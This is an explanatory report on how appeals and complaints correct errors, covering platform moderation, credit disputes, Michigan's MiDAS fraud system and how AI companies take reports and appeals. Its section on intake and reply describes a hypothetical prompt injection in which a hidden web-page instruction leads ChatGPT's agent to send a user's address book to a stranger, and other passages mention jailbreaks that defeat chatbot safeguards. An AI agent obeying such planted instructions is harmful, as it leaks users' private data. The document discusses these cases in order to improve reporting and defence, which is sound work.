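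TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated, so most of its errors probably came from software. It is harder to tell where errors came from on other platforms. X marked almost none of its decisions as automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their summary reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues observe that such inconsistencies have persisted despite new EU reporting rules. These inconsistencies prevent outsiders from comparing how often platforms reverse human and automated decisions.

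Very few users go on to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes brought to these bodies in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. According to the European Commission, in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in only 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

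Default decisions may account for much of the difference. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the dispute bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre made about 10,300 decisions and found for the user in 88% of them. In 7,378 cases it did so by default, only because the platform had not supplied the content. When it could examine the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. About half of the cases it examined concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. When a platform had removed a post, the centre overturned the decision in 52% of the cases it examined.

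More than 5,000 people brought eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but the centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of these disputes. Someone who wins by default could count as a success in the statistics and still be locked out of their account, because the centre's decisions are not binding and platforms do not consistently tell it whether they have carried them out.

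### Credit files

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on a study in which researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their credit reports. The sample was not limited to people who had chosen to complain. About a quarter found an error that could affect their credit score, and about a fifth had at least one report changed after disputing it.

More recent figures come from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards them to companies. The CFPB forwarded 5.3 million complaints about credit reports and similar files in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Companies closed 40% of these with "non-monetary relief", such as a corrected entry, and 51% with only an explanation. A consumer can complain about four companies at once, so the number of complaints is not the number of people or errors. In 88% of cases,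 consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company.

The average also combines very different results from the three main credit bureaus. The news organisation ProPublica (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. The rate at Equifax, which had agreed in January 2025 to reform its dispute process under a legally binding order, did not fall similarly.

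It is unlikely that errors almost disappeared from Experian's files within a year. ProPublica links the declines in reported relief to the Trump administration's cuts to the CFPB, while the credit bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate. The CFPB says that companies have applied the "relief" label differently, so changes in labelling may explain part of the fall. These explanations all concern how companies handle complaints, and each could be true even if the files had not improved.

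Lenders send most of this information to the credit bureaus electronically, but the complaint figures do not separate software errors from human ones. People may also not examine the disputes closely. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes about 38 million entries, or about 222,000 per worker. The company says it has since added staff but has not said how many.

### What a high reversal rate can mean

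An insurer that reverses four in five appealed refusals may have made the original decisions carelessly. Patients and doctors may also appeal only strong cases and accept refusals that were probably right. Or the reviewers may be lenient, perhaps because approving a doubtful request costs less than disputing it.

If success rates differed between insurers mostly because people chose to appeal strong cases, the insurers with the smallest share of refusals appealed should tend to have the highest success rates. In 2024, Kaiser had the smallest share, at 1.6%, but also the lowest success rate, at 51%. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because Kaiser is unusual: it generally runs its own hospitals.

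Outside review may also help explain why Medicare Advantage plans reverse refusals at a higher rate. When one of these plans upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, but Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic step. Federal inspectors have suggested that this step encourages Medicare Advantage plans to look more closely at appeals. If so, their higher rate partly reflects better reviewing.

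New evidence probably explains fewer reversals on social media than in health care. *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process makes it difficult for users to explain their objections or provide evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, most of Meta's reversals must come from reviewing the same post again, which means the company either misjudged the post the first time or applied a more lenient standard the second time.

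Rechecking a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed could test these explanations. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reviewers also re-examine a sample of successful appeals, without knowing how they ended, to test for leniency. Few organisations do either, but the state of Michigan eventually rechecked tens of thousands of unappealed decisions.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Government Technology reports that the system operated without human backup and went through cases dating back to 2007. Some of the people it falsely accused also faced criminal charges.

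Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes a 2016 review by the state auditor, in which only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The article calls this a 92% error rate, but the appeals alone don't establish that, because most of the system's fraud findings could still have been correct if few guilty people appealed.

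In this case, though, the true error rate was almost as bad. The agency rechecked 22,427 of the computer's findings and decided that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A review completed in August 2017 covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a penalty and the person had not appealed. MIRS News Service reported that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that the system had started and then referred to an investigator.

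People who never appealed a computer's finding were therefore nearly as likely to have been wrongly accused as people who appealed. This means that the tendency of people with strong cases to appeal can explain only a little of the 92%. Investigators' findings were wrong less often, perhaps partly because investigators received different cases, but the error rate was still very high even with a person involved.

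The review overturned 43,928 fraud findings that no appeal had challenged. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) put the refunds at $20.8 million. Some of the people affected had waited nearly four years.

The state auditor found that one reason for their silence was the agency's failure in 2014 to give the people it accused adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. Those who did appeal sometimes won rulings that mentioned a problem with the system's data, but a ruling in one person's case did not help others who had never received adequate notice.

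In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case. The full review of past cases came later, after a congressman called for one. Residents and a legal centre also sued, and the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement while staff were still rechecking about 50,000 cases.

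### Who appeals, and what it costs them

Even someone who receives a clear notice may need help. In Medicare Advantage, a doctor can appeal for a patient who is too ill to do so. Organisations can bring disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, which credits user groups with making March 2026 its busiest month. People who act alone may have trouble knowing where to appeal. Nearly half of the 24,000 disputes the centre received were outside its remit or lacked the necessary information.

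Appeals also take time. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, a long wait for someone who earns a living from a suspended account. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), all three main credit bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to answer complaints by mid-2025. Most of the consumers who complained said they had already been through a dispute with the bureau.

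Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to remove a $240,000 student debt from her credit report. The debt belonged to her former husband, and the loan's account manager had confirmed in writing that she was not responsible for it. ProPublica reports that the entry cut her credit score by about 85 points and jeopardised her plan to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus, complained to the CFPB and sent another dispute by certified mail. None of this got the entry removed, and she sued in January 2026. Many people with less experience and weaker documents will probably give up sooner.

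EU law also lets platforms suspend the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. Platforms reported about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube made 1.5 million. YouTube reverses few decisions, so it may receive many unfounded complaints. But the threat of suspension may also discourage users who have lost several complaints from making another, even when it is justified.

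Agarwal and colleagues warn that groups who appeal less get less protection from any check based on appeals. Those groups are hard to identify. The Medicare figures, for example, are totals for each insurance contract, so they cannot show whether poorer patients are less likely to appeal than richer ones with the same kind of refusal.

### Appeals written with AI

A chatbot can draft a complaint in seconds, which removes some of the work that discourages people from appealing. The CFPB received about 352,000 complaints of all kinds in 2019, 1.7 million in 2023 and 6.6 million in 2025. It attributes the increase partly to large language models and AI agents, but also to credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, and to social media influencers who encourage followers to complain.

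Nobody has published a count of complaints written with AI, so we don't know how much of the increase is due to AI. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI may have made it cheaper for credit-repair firms to file complaints, which they were already doing.

The CFPB has described its system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Some complaints are certainly bad. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 because they suspected the consumer of fraud. But one credit bureau returned more than 90% of those, which suggests that companies apply very different standards. The three main credit bureaus reported giving relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. Even allowing for inconsistent labels, many of the growing number of complaints were evidently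 about real errors.

AI could help appeals correct more errors even as their success rate falls. Suppose that, with an AI tool to draft their appeals, 30% of the applicants the lender wrongly refused now appeal, as do 20% of those it rightly refused. The lender now receives 2,100 appeals instead of 280. If its reviewers are as accurate as before, they reverse 240 wrong refusals and 90 correct ones. The success rate halves to about 16%, but the share of wrong refusals corrected triples to 24%.

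That result depends on reviewers keeping up with more than seven times as many appeals. If the extra work led them to recognise only a quarter of the wrong refusals, they would correct 75 errors, fewer than the 80 they corrected before the tool existed.

Organisations can also respond by making it harder to complain. The CFPB now requires people who create online accounts to verify an email address and a mobile number. It also tells consumers to dispute errors with the credit bureau first, and is considering letting bureaus return complaints from people who have not done so. But consumers and bureaus often disagree about whether the consumer had already disputed the error. About 90% of consumers with the relevant kinds of complaint said they had already tried to fix the problem, while Equifax confirmed this in only about 37% of its cases and TransUnion in about 30%.

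Filters meant to stop mass-produced complaints can also catch genuine ones. ProPublica notes that the CFPB and a House subcommittee both found that the credit bureaus' methods for spotting third-party involvement were too broad. When Sheppard sent her dispute by certified mail and enclosed the letter from the loan's account manager, TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request had come from her.

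## How do AI companies collect reports, and who reads them?

When a chatbot gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine, the user can only send a report, and the company largely decides what to do with it. Who reads the report depends on how it arrives. At OpenAI, a security researcher's submission goes to a team that sorts such reports, while an ordinary user who presses thumbs-down has no assurance that anybody will look at the feedback.

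### Buttons, forms and bounties

OpenAI says users can report a dangerous answer in ChatGPT by tapping the thumbs-down below it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI's Model Quality team may review reported web domains and other content, and may add filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable sources. OpenAI does not promise that the team will review or reply to any particular report.

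Clicking thumbs up or down can also disclose more than the user expects. When someone rates one of Claude's answers, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. The same terms apply to commercial customers. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback, which it may do to train its models. Removing the link doesn't remove personal details that the user typed into the conversation, and it makes it harder for the company to write back with a question or an answer.

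OpenAI's *Report Content* page is a public web form for reporting illegal content or breaches of the company's policies. OpenAI keeps reports confidential and says the reporter should get an acknowledgement, but warns that it may be unable to act on a report that lacks detail. *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), the company's moderation policy, says OpenAI aims to review reports as quickly as possible and will tell people whether it took action "as appropriate", so a reporter may learn only that the report arrived.

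A few channels are open to bystanders. Anyone who sees a shared ChatGPT conversation can report it without signing in, as OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains. British users can also complain to OpenAI that it is violating the UK's Online Safety Act.

Other routes are hard to follow. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer says the company's safety system rejected an image request. According to the error message, anyone who disagreed could contact OpenAI through its help site and quote the request number. The developer found no form there. Another participant explained that users could contact OpenAI through a small chat window in the corner of the page.

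Researchers who find serious faults can report them through a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for qualifying reports. OpenAI's security bounty paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month, OpenAI (2026) added a separate bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action. The index of Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages also has separate entries for reporting content, disclosing vulnerabilities and joining its model safety bounty.

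Many companies make even the basic feedback button hard to use. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academics and eBay, examined 40 popular products. Eight had no way to give feedback on their AI features. Most of the others did not tell users what would happen to their feedback, who would see it or what data would be sent with it. Some products sent the user's vote before showing the privacy notice.

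The researchers then had 13 American eBay users try a prototype. Participants readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful answer. But some who had to report something harmful, or a technical fault, first looked for a report option or customer support instead, especially if they thought the thumbs were just a vote. OpenAI puts its option for safety concerns behind the thumbs-down, where these people might not look.

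Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and adding a separate "Report a problem" option. Wording also mattered, because participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and doubted they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law. The study had thirteen participants, all users of one shopping site, so it can reveal a confusing design but not how many reports a company loses because of it.

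The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, did field research on ChatGPT and concluded that the chatbot falls short of baseline expectations for reporting, according to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

### From intake to reply

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a web page, and when ChatGPT's agent reads the page, it sends her address book to a stranger. Security specialists call this a prompt injection. OpenAI's safety bounty covers such attacks, so she reports it through Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme.

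OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams first decide which programme the report belongs to, and can move it from one to the other. A flaw that let her open another customer's files would go to the security bounty. The teams also need to check for duplicates. Bounty programmes generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so she may earn nothing if somebody else reported it first. A duplicate report is still useful to the company because it suggests that the flaw is easy to find.

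A reviewer then rates the severity, considering how much damage the attack could do and how easily someone could carry it out. Bugcrowd's usual scale runs from P1, the most serious, to P5. If an agent does something harmful that is not on OpenAI's list of examples, the researcher has to show "plausible and material harm".

The attack also has to be reproducible. This is harder with AI than with ordinary software, because the same prompt can produce different results. OpenAI requires a prompt injection of this kind to work at least 50% of the time. If the researcher tried hers only ten times, she could easily get a misleading result. An attack that really works 60% of the time would succeed fewer than five times in about 17% of such tests, and one that really works 30% of the time would succeed at least five times in about 15% of them.

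The threshold makes more sense as a way to limit how many unreliable findings staff have to investigate. It is a poor measure of harm, because an attack that works one time in twenty would succeed about 50,000 times if criminals tried it on a million people.

Once the staff have reproduced the attack, someone has to assign the flaw to a team that can fix it. The team might retrain the model, filter what the agent reads, or make the agent ask permission before it sends anything. Until then, the company can't tell the researcher whether it accepts her report or what it will pay.

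OpenAI considers rewards case by case for problems outside its listed categories if the report identifies a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher can meet this condition more easily for a mistake in an agent's permissions than for a chatbot's habit of flattering users, which may have no single cause.

The user who got the wrong dose is in a weaker position than the researcher. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need to know which model and version gave an answer, whether the person used the developer's website or another company's product, and where the person was. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A button inside the app could attach many of these details automatically, but someone filling in a public form has to know them.

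### Why companies limit what they accept

One practical reason companies don't treat every message like a bounty submission is volume. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), such as those that produce only rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. Without some such exclusion, reviewers could spend most of their time on minor reports. OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for more serious jailbreaks, such as those involving biological risks.

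Another reason is that people can file false reports to get someone else's content removed. OpenAI warns that it may act against anyone who misuses its complaints process, but the warning would be fairer if the company explained what counts as misuse.

Confidentiality protects the people named in a report and keeps criminals from learning about attacks that still work. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company fixed the problem. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

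### Appeals over closed accounts

Closing someone's account is a decision about them, and the main AI companies accept appeals. OpenAI's listed reasons for closing an account include breaching its usage policies, sharing the account, signs that someone has broken into it, and failing to complete an identity or age check. If Italian users don't prove their age within 60 days, OpenAI disables their accounts until they do.

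An OpenAI user whose account is closed can appeal through a link in the email announcing the closure, or through a public form if they cannot open the email. OpenAI sends users who received no email to its help chat. In its moderation policy, OpenAI says it "may" explain its decision and "may" reassess it, but commits to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds.

Anthropic's users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, according to the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The company warns that replies are slower than usual because of a recent launch and more email. Users of the Chinese chatbot Kimi appeal by email and are promised a reply "as soon as possible", according to its *Account Suspension and Appeals*. None of the three companies gives a deadline in these instructions.

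Anthropic publishes figures for its bans:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between Anthropic's January report (Anthropic, 2026) and its July update (Anthropic, 2026). Appeals stayed at around 3.5% of bans, but the share that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The totals do not separate bans for fraud from bans for living in an unsupported country, so outsiders cannot tell which kind was wrong more often.

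In November 2026 many ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts. According to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI told one user, who was paying $200 a month for the Pro plan, that the account was linked to another it had closed earlier. The user denied having any other account and appealed, and about an hour later was told that the ban stood. Other people lost access to notes and diaries they had kept in ChatGPT.

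Some of these bans were probably right. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that accounts whose owners had resold or shared access were among those hit hardest. But it also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after he did some reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works). Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

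An appeal is a clumsy remedy when the company already knows that it caused the error. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella wrote that a bug had closed accounts and that OpenAI was rejecting the resulting appeals without explanation. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's support staff, confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, said the company had resolved it, and asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. OpenAI had fixed the bug but was relying on the remaining users to ask for their accounts back, although it was better placed to work out which accounts the bug had closed.

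### One form for several recipients

A flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models. A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of four chatbots may have to fill in four forms, and several more if she wants to report it to security agencies and public databases. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to replace these with a single form.

They first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and groups that record AI incidents. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The security researchers among these experts tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

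| Reporting system | What people can report | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
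| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, flaws and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, flaws and incidents in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The comparison revealed five recurring problems. Many AI researchers did not know that the channels existed, and they could not easily find out how each one treated anonymity or publication. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The systems also differ in what they cover, and the differences are sometimes hard to predict. For instance, Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty accepts only three.

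Short report forms often leave out details that developers need, while long ones discourage people from finishing. Organisations seldom pass reports on in a format that others can use. Few give guidance on handling sexual images of children, even though keeping or sending such an image as evidence may be a crime.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the appropriate authorities and cannot submit the material through the form. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but a researcher with a lot of evidence can fill in up to thirty.

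The software then suggests recipients, such as the developer of the system she named, a security agency and an incident database. She can choose among them or download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI delivers the report by email or directly to the recipient's software, in a standard format that computers can sort. It does not keep a copy by default.

FLARE-AI was still a public demonstration when Longpre and colleagues described it. Several organisations had promised to connect their systems to it, but the paper doesn't report how many reports were sent or flaws fixed, and it leaves to later research whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Sending details of an unfixed flaw to more people also increases the risk of a leak. A company that ignores reports sent through its own form could also ignore those sent through FLARE-AI.

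### Errors that users do not report

A company can also look for problems without waiting for complaints. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company combines user reports in the EU with automated classifiers, which are versions of Claude that monitor conversations for particular breaches of its rules. However, a classifier checks only for the kinds of harm its designers chose.

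Anthropic built another tool, Clio, to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. As Tamkin and colleagues described it in 2024, a model first summarises each conversation without identifying details. Clio groups similar summaries, a model gives each group a title, and the software discards groups that come from too few people. Staff can then study the groups without reading individual conversations. They found some of the classifiers' mistakes this way, such as treating job seekers' requests for help with their CVs as suspicious.

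Usage logs include people who would never press a feedback button, so they avoid one of the main weaknesses of volunteered reports. But the logs usually end before the harm occurs. A user who takes the wrong dose may not return to tell the chatbot that they fell ill. Clio might put their conversation in a large group about medicines, where nothing would mark the answer as wrong. A report from that user would be more useful, because they know what happened next.

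People also use social media to describe what happened next. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google researchers, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 as being about harm from AI. That total is too high, because in a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the model had picked out did not belong. Many of the posts also describe routine frustrations with a product.

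Even so, some problems showed up in the posts quickly. In August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, posts from people grieving for a chatbot companion surged within days. They surged again in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues found no comparable harm in the expert lists of AI risks they reviewed. But they studied the posts afterwards, and a company would have to run the search continuously to get the warning in time.

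Public incident databases are slower because they rely heavily on news coverage. According to Rowe and colleagues, the AI Incident Database holds over 1,600 reports, and the OECD's monitor, which collects incidents from international news, holds over 17,000. Journalists are more likely to write about a fatal crash than about incorrect tax advice, so both can easily miss small errors that affect many people.

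### What the EU code of practice asks for

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories agree to monitor these models after release, and the code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels and running bug bounties. They also agree to make it easier for users and other third parties to report serious incidents.

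A developer that learns of a serious incident must notify the EU's AI Office within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure and within fifteen if it seriously harms someone's health. The code sets no comparable deadline for replying to the person who reported the incident. A copyright holder who objects to how a company gathered its training data has a better claim to an answer than a user whom the company's chatbot misled about a medicine, because another chapter requires signatories to give copyright holders a contact point and handle their well-founded complaints within a reasonable time.

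### People who never used the system

Most company channels are designed for people who have seen the output and know which system produced it. Someone harmed by another person's use of AI may know neither the output nor the system. On Reddit, Rowe and colleagues found people targeted with fake sexual images, and people worried that their doctors had typed their medical details into an AI tool. The patients have no conversation to rate and may not know which company to contact.

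Even social media gives an incomplete picture of these cases. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person posting. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the posts probably underrepresent other people's experiences. The 49 experts who contributed to FLARE-AI came from companies, universities and other organisations, and Longpre and colleagues did not consult ordinary users or affected people as a separate group.

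These channels also miss the refused borrower. If the developer of the lender's system provides a feedback button, it is on the loan officer's screen. The officer sees a refusal that matches the credit file and has no reason to press the button.

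## How can many single reports prove a fault in the system?

Suppose 500 applicants, including the borrower with the false default, tell the lender they think it wrongly refused them. Customers of one creditor make up only a fifth of the lender's applicants but sent 200 of these reports, or two fifths. This difference is evidence that something may be wrong with the creditor's data feed, and no one could see it from a single report.

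Aggregated reporting looks for such patterns. Dai and colleagues, who proposed it for AI, define it by three components. People affected by a particular system report their own experiences with it. Someone combines the reports as they arrive to work out how the system behaves. Certain results then lead to action, such as withdrawing an update or opening an investigation. Neither a database of news stories about many different AI systems nor a bug bounty that settles each report separately meets this definition. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for an AI system.

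### Who should collect the reports?

A developer that collects reports about its own system knows when it released each update and can change whatever turns out to be wrong. For example, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind Hyperscribe, an AI tool that documents medical appointments, linked each of 107 comments from clinicians to a record of its investigation. In one fix, the team rewrote a prompt so that the tool distinguished past medication orders from current ones. But a developer can also define the problem narrowly or keep an embarrassing result to itself.

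An outside group has no such conflict of interest, but it has little information beyond the reports and can only use publicity or the courts to press the developer to act. Funding is also a difficulty, because many outside audits depend on foundation grants. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a defunct browser extension that helped drivers find discrepancies in their pay.

A client organisation cannot rewrite the product, but it can change how its staff use it and take its complaints to the supplier. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied one such organisation, a large American hospital system whose doctors used an AI scribe to write up appointments. Doctors could type a comment about any note. Software grouped comments on similar subjects, and the researchers read the groups to check that they made sense.

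Of the 390 comments that concerned safety, 72 (18.5%) were about medication errors, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. The hospital learned what kind of error to look for, but not how often the scribe made these errors, because doctors had commented on only 467 of 50,123 appointments. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and some of them may have corrected the notes without telling anyone.

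Another 67 comments concerned sleep medicine and seem to reflect a single sleep specialist who commented often. The errors were worth reporting, but they don't necessarily show that the scribe handled that specialty badly, since it may have made just as many in other specialties whose doctors didn't comment.

### Looking for patterns and forwarding complaints

The American government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) shows how much depends on what an organisation does with the reports it receives. VAERS accepts reports from anyone about health problems after a vaccination, even if they are unsure that the vaccine was the cause. Doctors and manufacturers must report certain problems. The CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that staff look for "signals", meaning patterns or unusually high numbers of reports. Scientists may then use other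 data to find out whether a signal reflects a real risk. Most of the reported events are unrelated to vaccination.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) mainly forwards complaints to companies. In 2025 it forwarded 97% of them within a day, according to Orrick (2026). This suits a borrower who wants a reply about her own file. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from patterns in the complaints, although academics had found worrying trends in the same data.

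National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* describes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database as an early warning system that prompts the bureau to investigate companies. The Consumer Federation of America says state attorneys general use it in the same way. The bureau can look for patterns in complaints, but its procedure guarantees only that it will forward each one.

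Outsiders now have less material for finding patterns themselves. In August 2026 the bureau announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their problems and its charts of the data (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations*, 2026). AFSA, a lenders' trade association, welcomed the decision in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026), quoting the bureau's description of the accounts as a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences".

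The description is accurate, but it applies equally to VAERS. A one-sided sample can still justify an investigation, as long as nobody treats the sample itself as a finding. Without the written accounts, researchers will find it harder to tell whether a hundred complaints about one credit bureau describe the same error or different ones.

### Reports need something to compare them with

In 2020 the software organisation Mozilla released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 1,662 of the 37,380 volunteers who installed the extension sent a total of 3,362 reports. The extension also counted how many videos the volunteers watched, including volunteers who never reported anything.

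Mozilla could therefore calculate rates as well as totals. Volunteers reported 17.5 of every 10,000 videos they watched in countries where English is not the main language, and 11.0 in countries where it is. Mozilla left out two volunteers who had sent 231 and 109 reports, because nobody else had sent more than 65.

Mozilla's best-known figure, that 71% of the reports concerned videos recommended by YouTube, shows why reports need a comparison. YouTube had attributed at least 70% of all viewing time to its recommendations, so recommended videos would be expected to make up about that share of reports even if they were no worse than other videos. Mozilla's finding that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for is better evidence.

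Even a good rate measures how often people report problems, not how often the system is at fault. Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports and estimated that, under YouTube's own rules, 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. Mozilla acknowledged that people in different countries may have different reporting habits, which could explain some of the gap between languages. YouTube responded publicly to the findings but never disclosed whether they led it to change its recommendations.

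FairFare, a tool for ride-hailing drivers, avoids some of these problems by collecting complete records instead of complaints. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built it with a Colorado union that wanted to know how much of each fare Uber kept (*FairFare*, 2025). The researchers first proposed asking passengers to scan a code and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger might complain and Uber might then close the driver's account, so the researchers switched to a service that retrieves a driver's past trips once the driver logs in.

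Forty-five drivers shared records of 76,625 trips, on which Uber kept an average of 30% of the fare, excluding tips. Drivers who answered a survey had guessed 55%, compared with an actual rate of 33%. The records therefore gave drivers evidence and also showed that their own guesses were too high. The 30% average may be somewhat too high, because the researchers removed trips on which Uber lost money, such as those where it gave the passenger a discount.

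Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with a direct effect on legislation, but Calacci and colleagues are more cautious. Organisers told them that the data had helped in negotiations over a 2024 Colorado law, which requires companies to show drivers both what the passenger paid and what the driver received. But the researchers could not trace any wording in the law to their figures. The organisers also found extreme examples, such as trips on which Uber kept 80% of the fare, more useful than averages.

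### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

The lender knows that customers of one creditor make up 20% of its applicants but send 40% of the reports it receives. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what such an imbalance can prove. If these customers are the group $G$, their share of the population is $\mu_G^0 = 0.2$ and their share of the reports is $\mu_G = 0.4$. The ratio $\mu_G/\mu_G^0$ is 2, so the group sends twice as many reports as its size would suggest.

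The group might suffer more errors, or it might be readier to complain. To separate these explanations, let $\rho$ be the number of reports per harmful decision in the whole population and $\rho_G$ the same ratio within the group. Suppose the group over-reports by at most a factor $b$, so that $\rho_G\le b\rho$. If $\mu_G/\mu_G^0$ is at least some number $\beta$, the group's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate, satisfies:

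$$\mathrm{RR}_G=\frac{\Pr[Y\mid G]}{\Pr[Y]}=\frac{\Pr[R\mid G]}{\Pr[R]}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\rho_G}=\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\rho_G}\ge\frac{\beta}{b}$$

$Y$ means that the system harms a person, and $R$ means that the person reports it. The first step replaces rates of harm with rates of reporting, the second uses Bayes' rule, and the last applies the two assumptions. If the creditor's customers file at most 1.25 times as many reports per mistake as applicants in general, their risk is at least 2/1.25 = 1.6 times the average.

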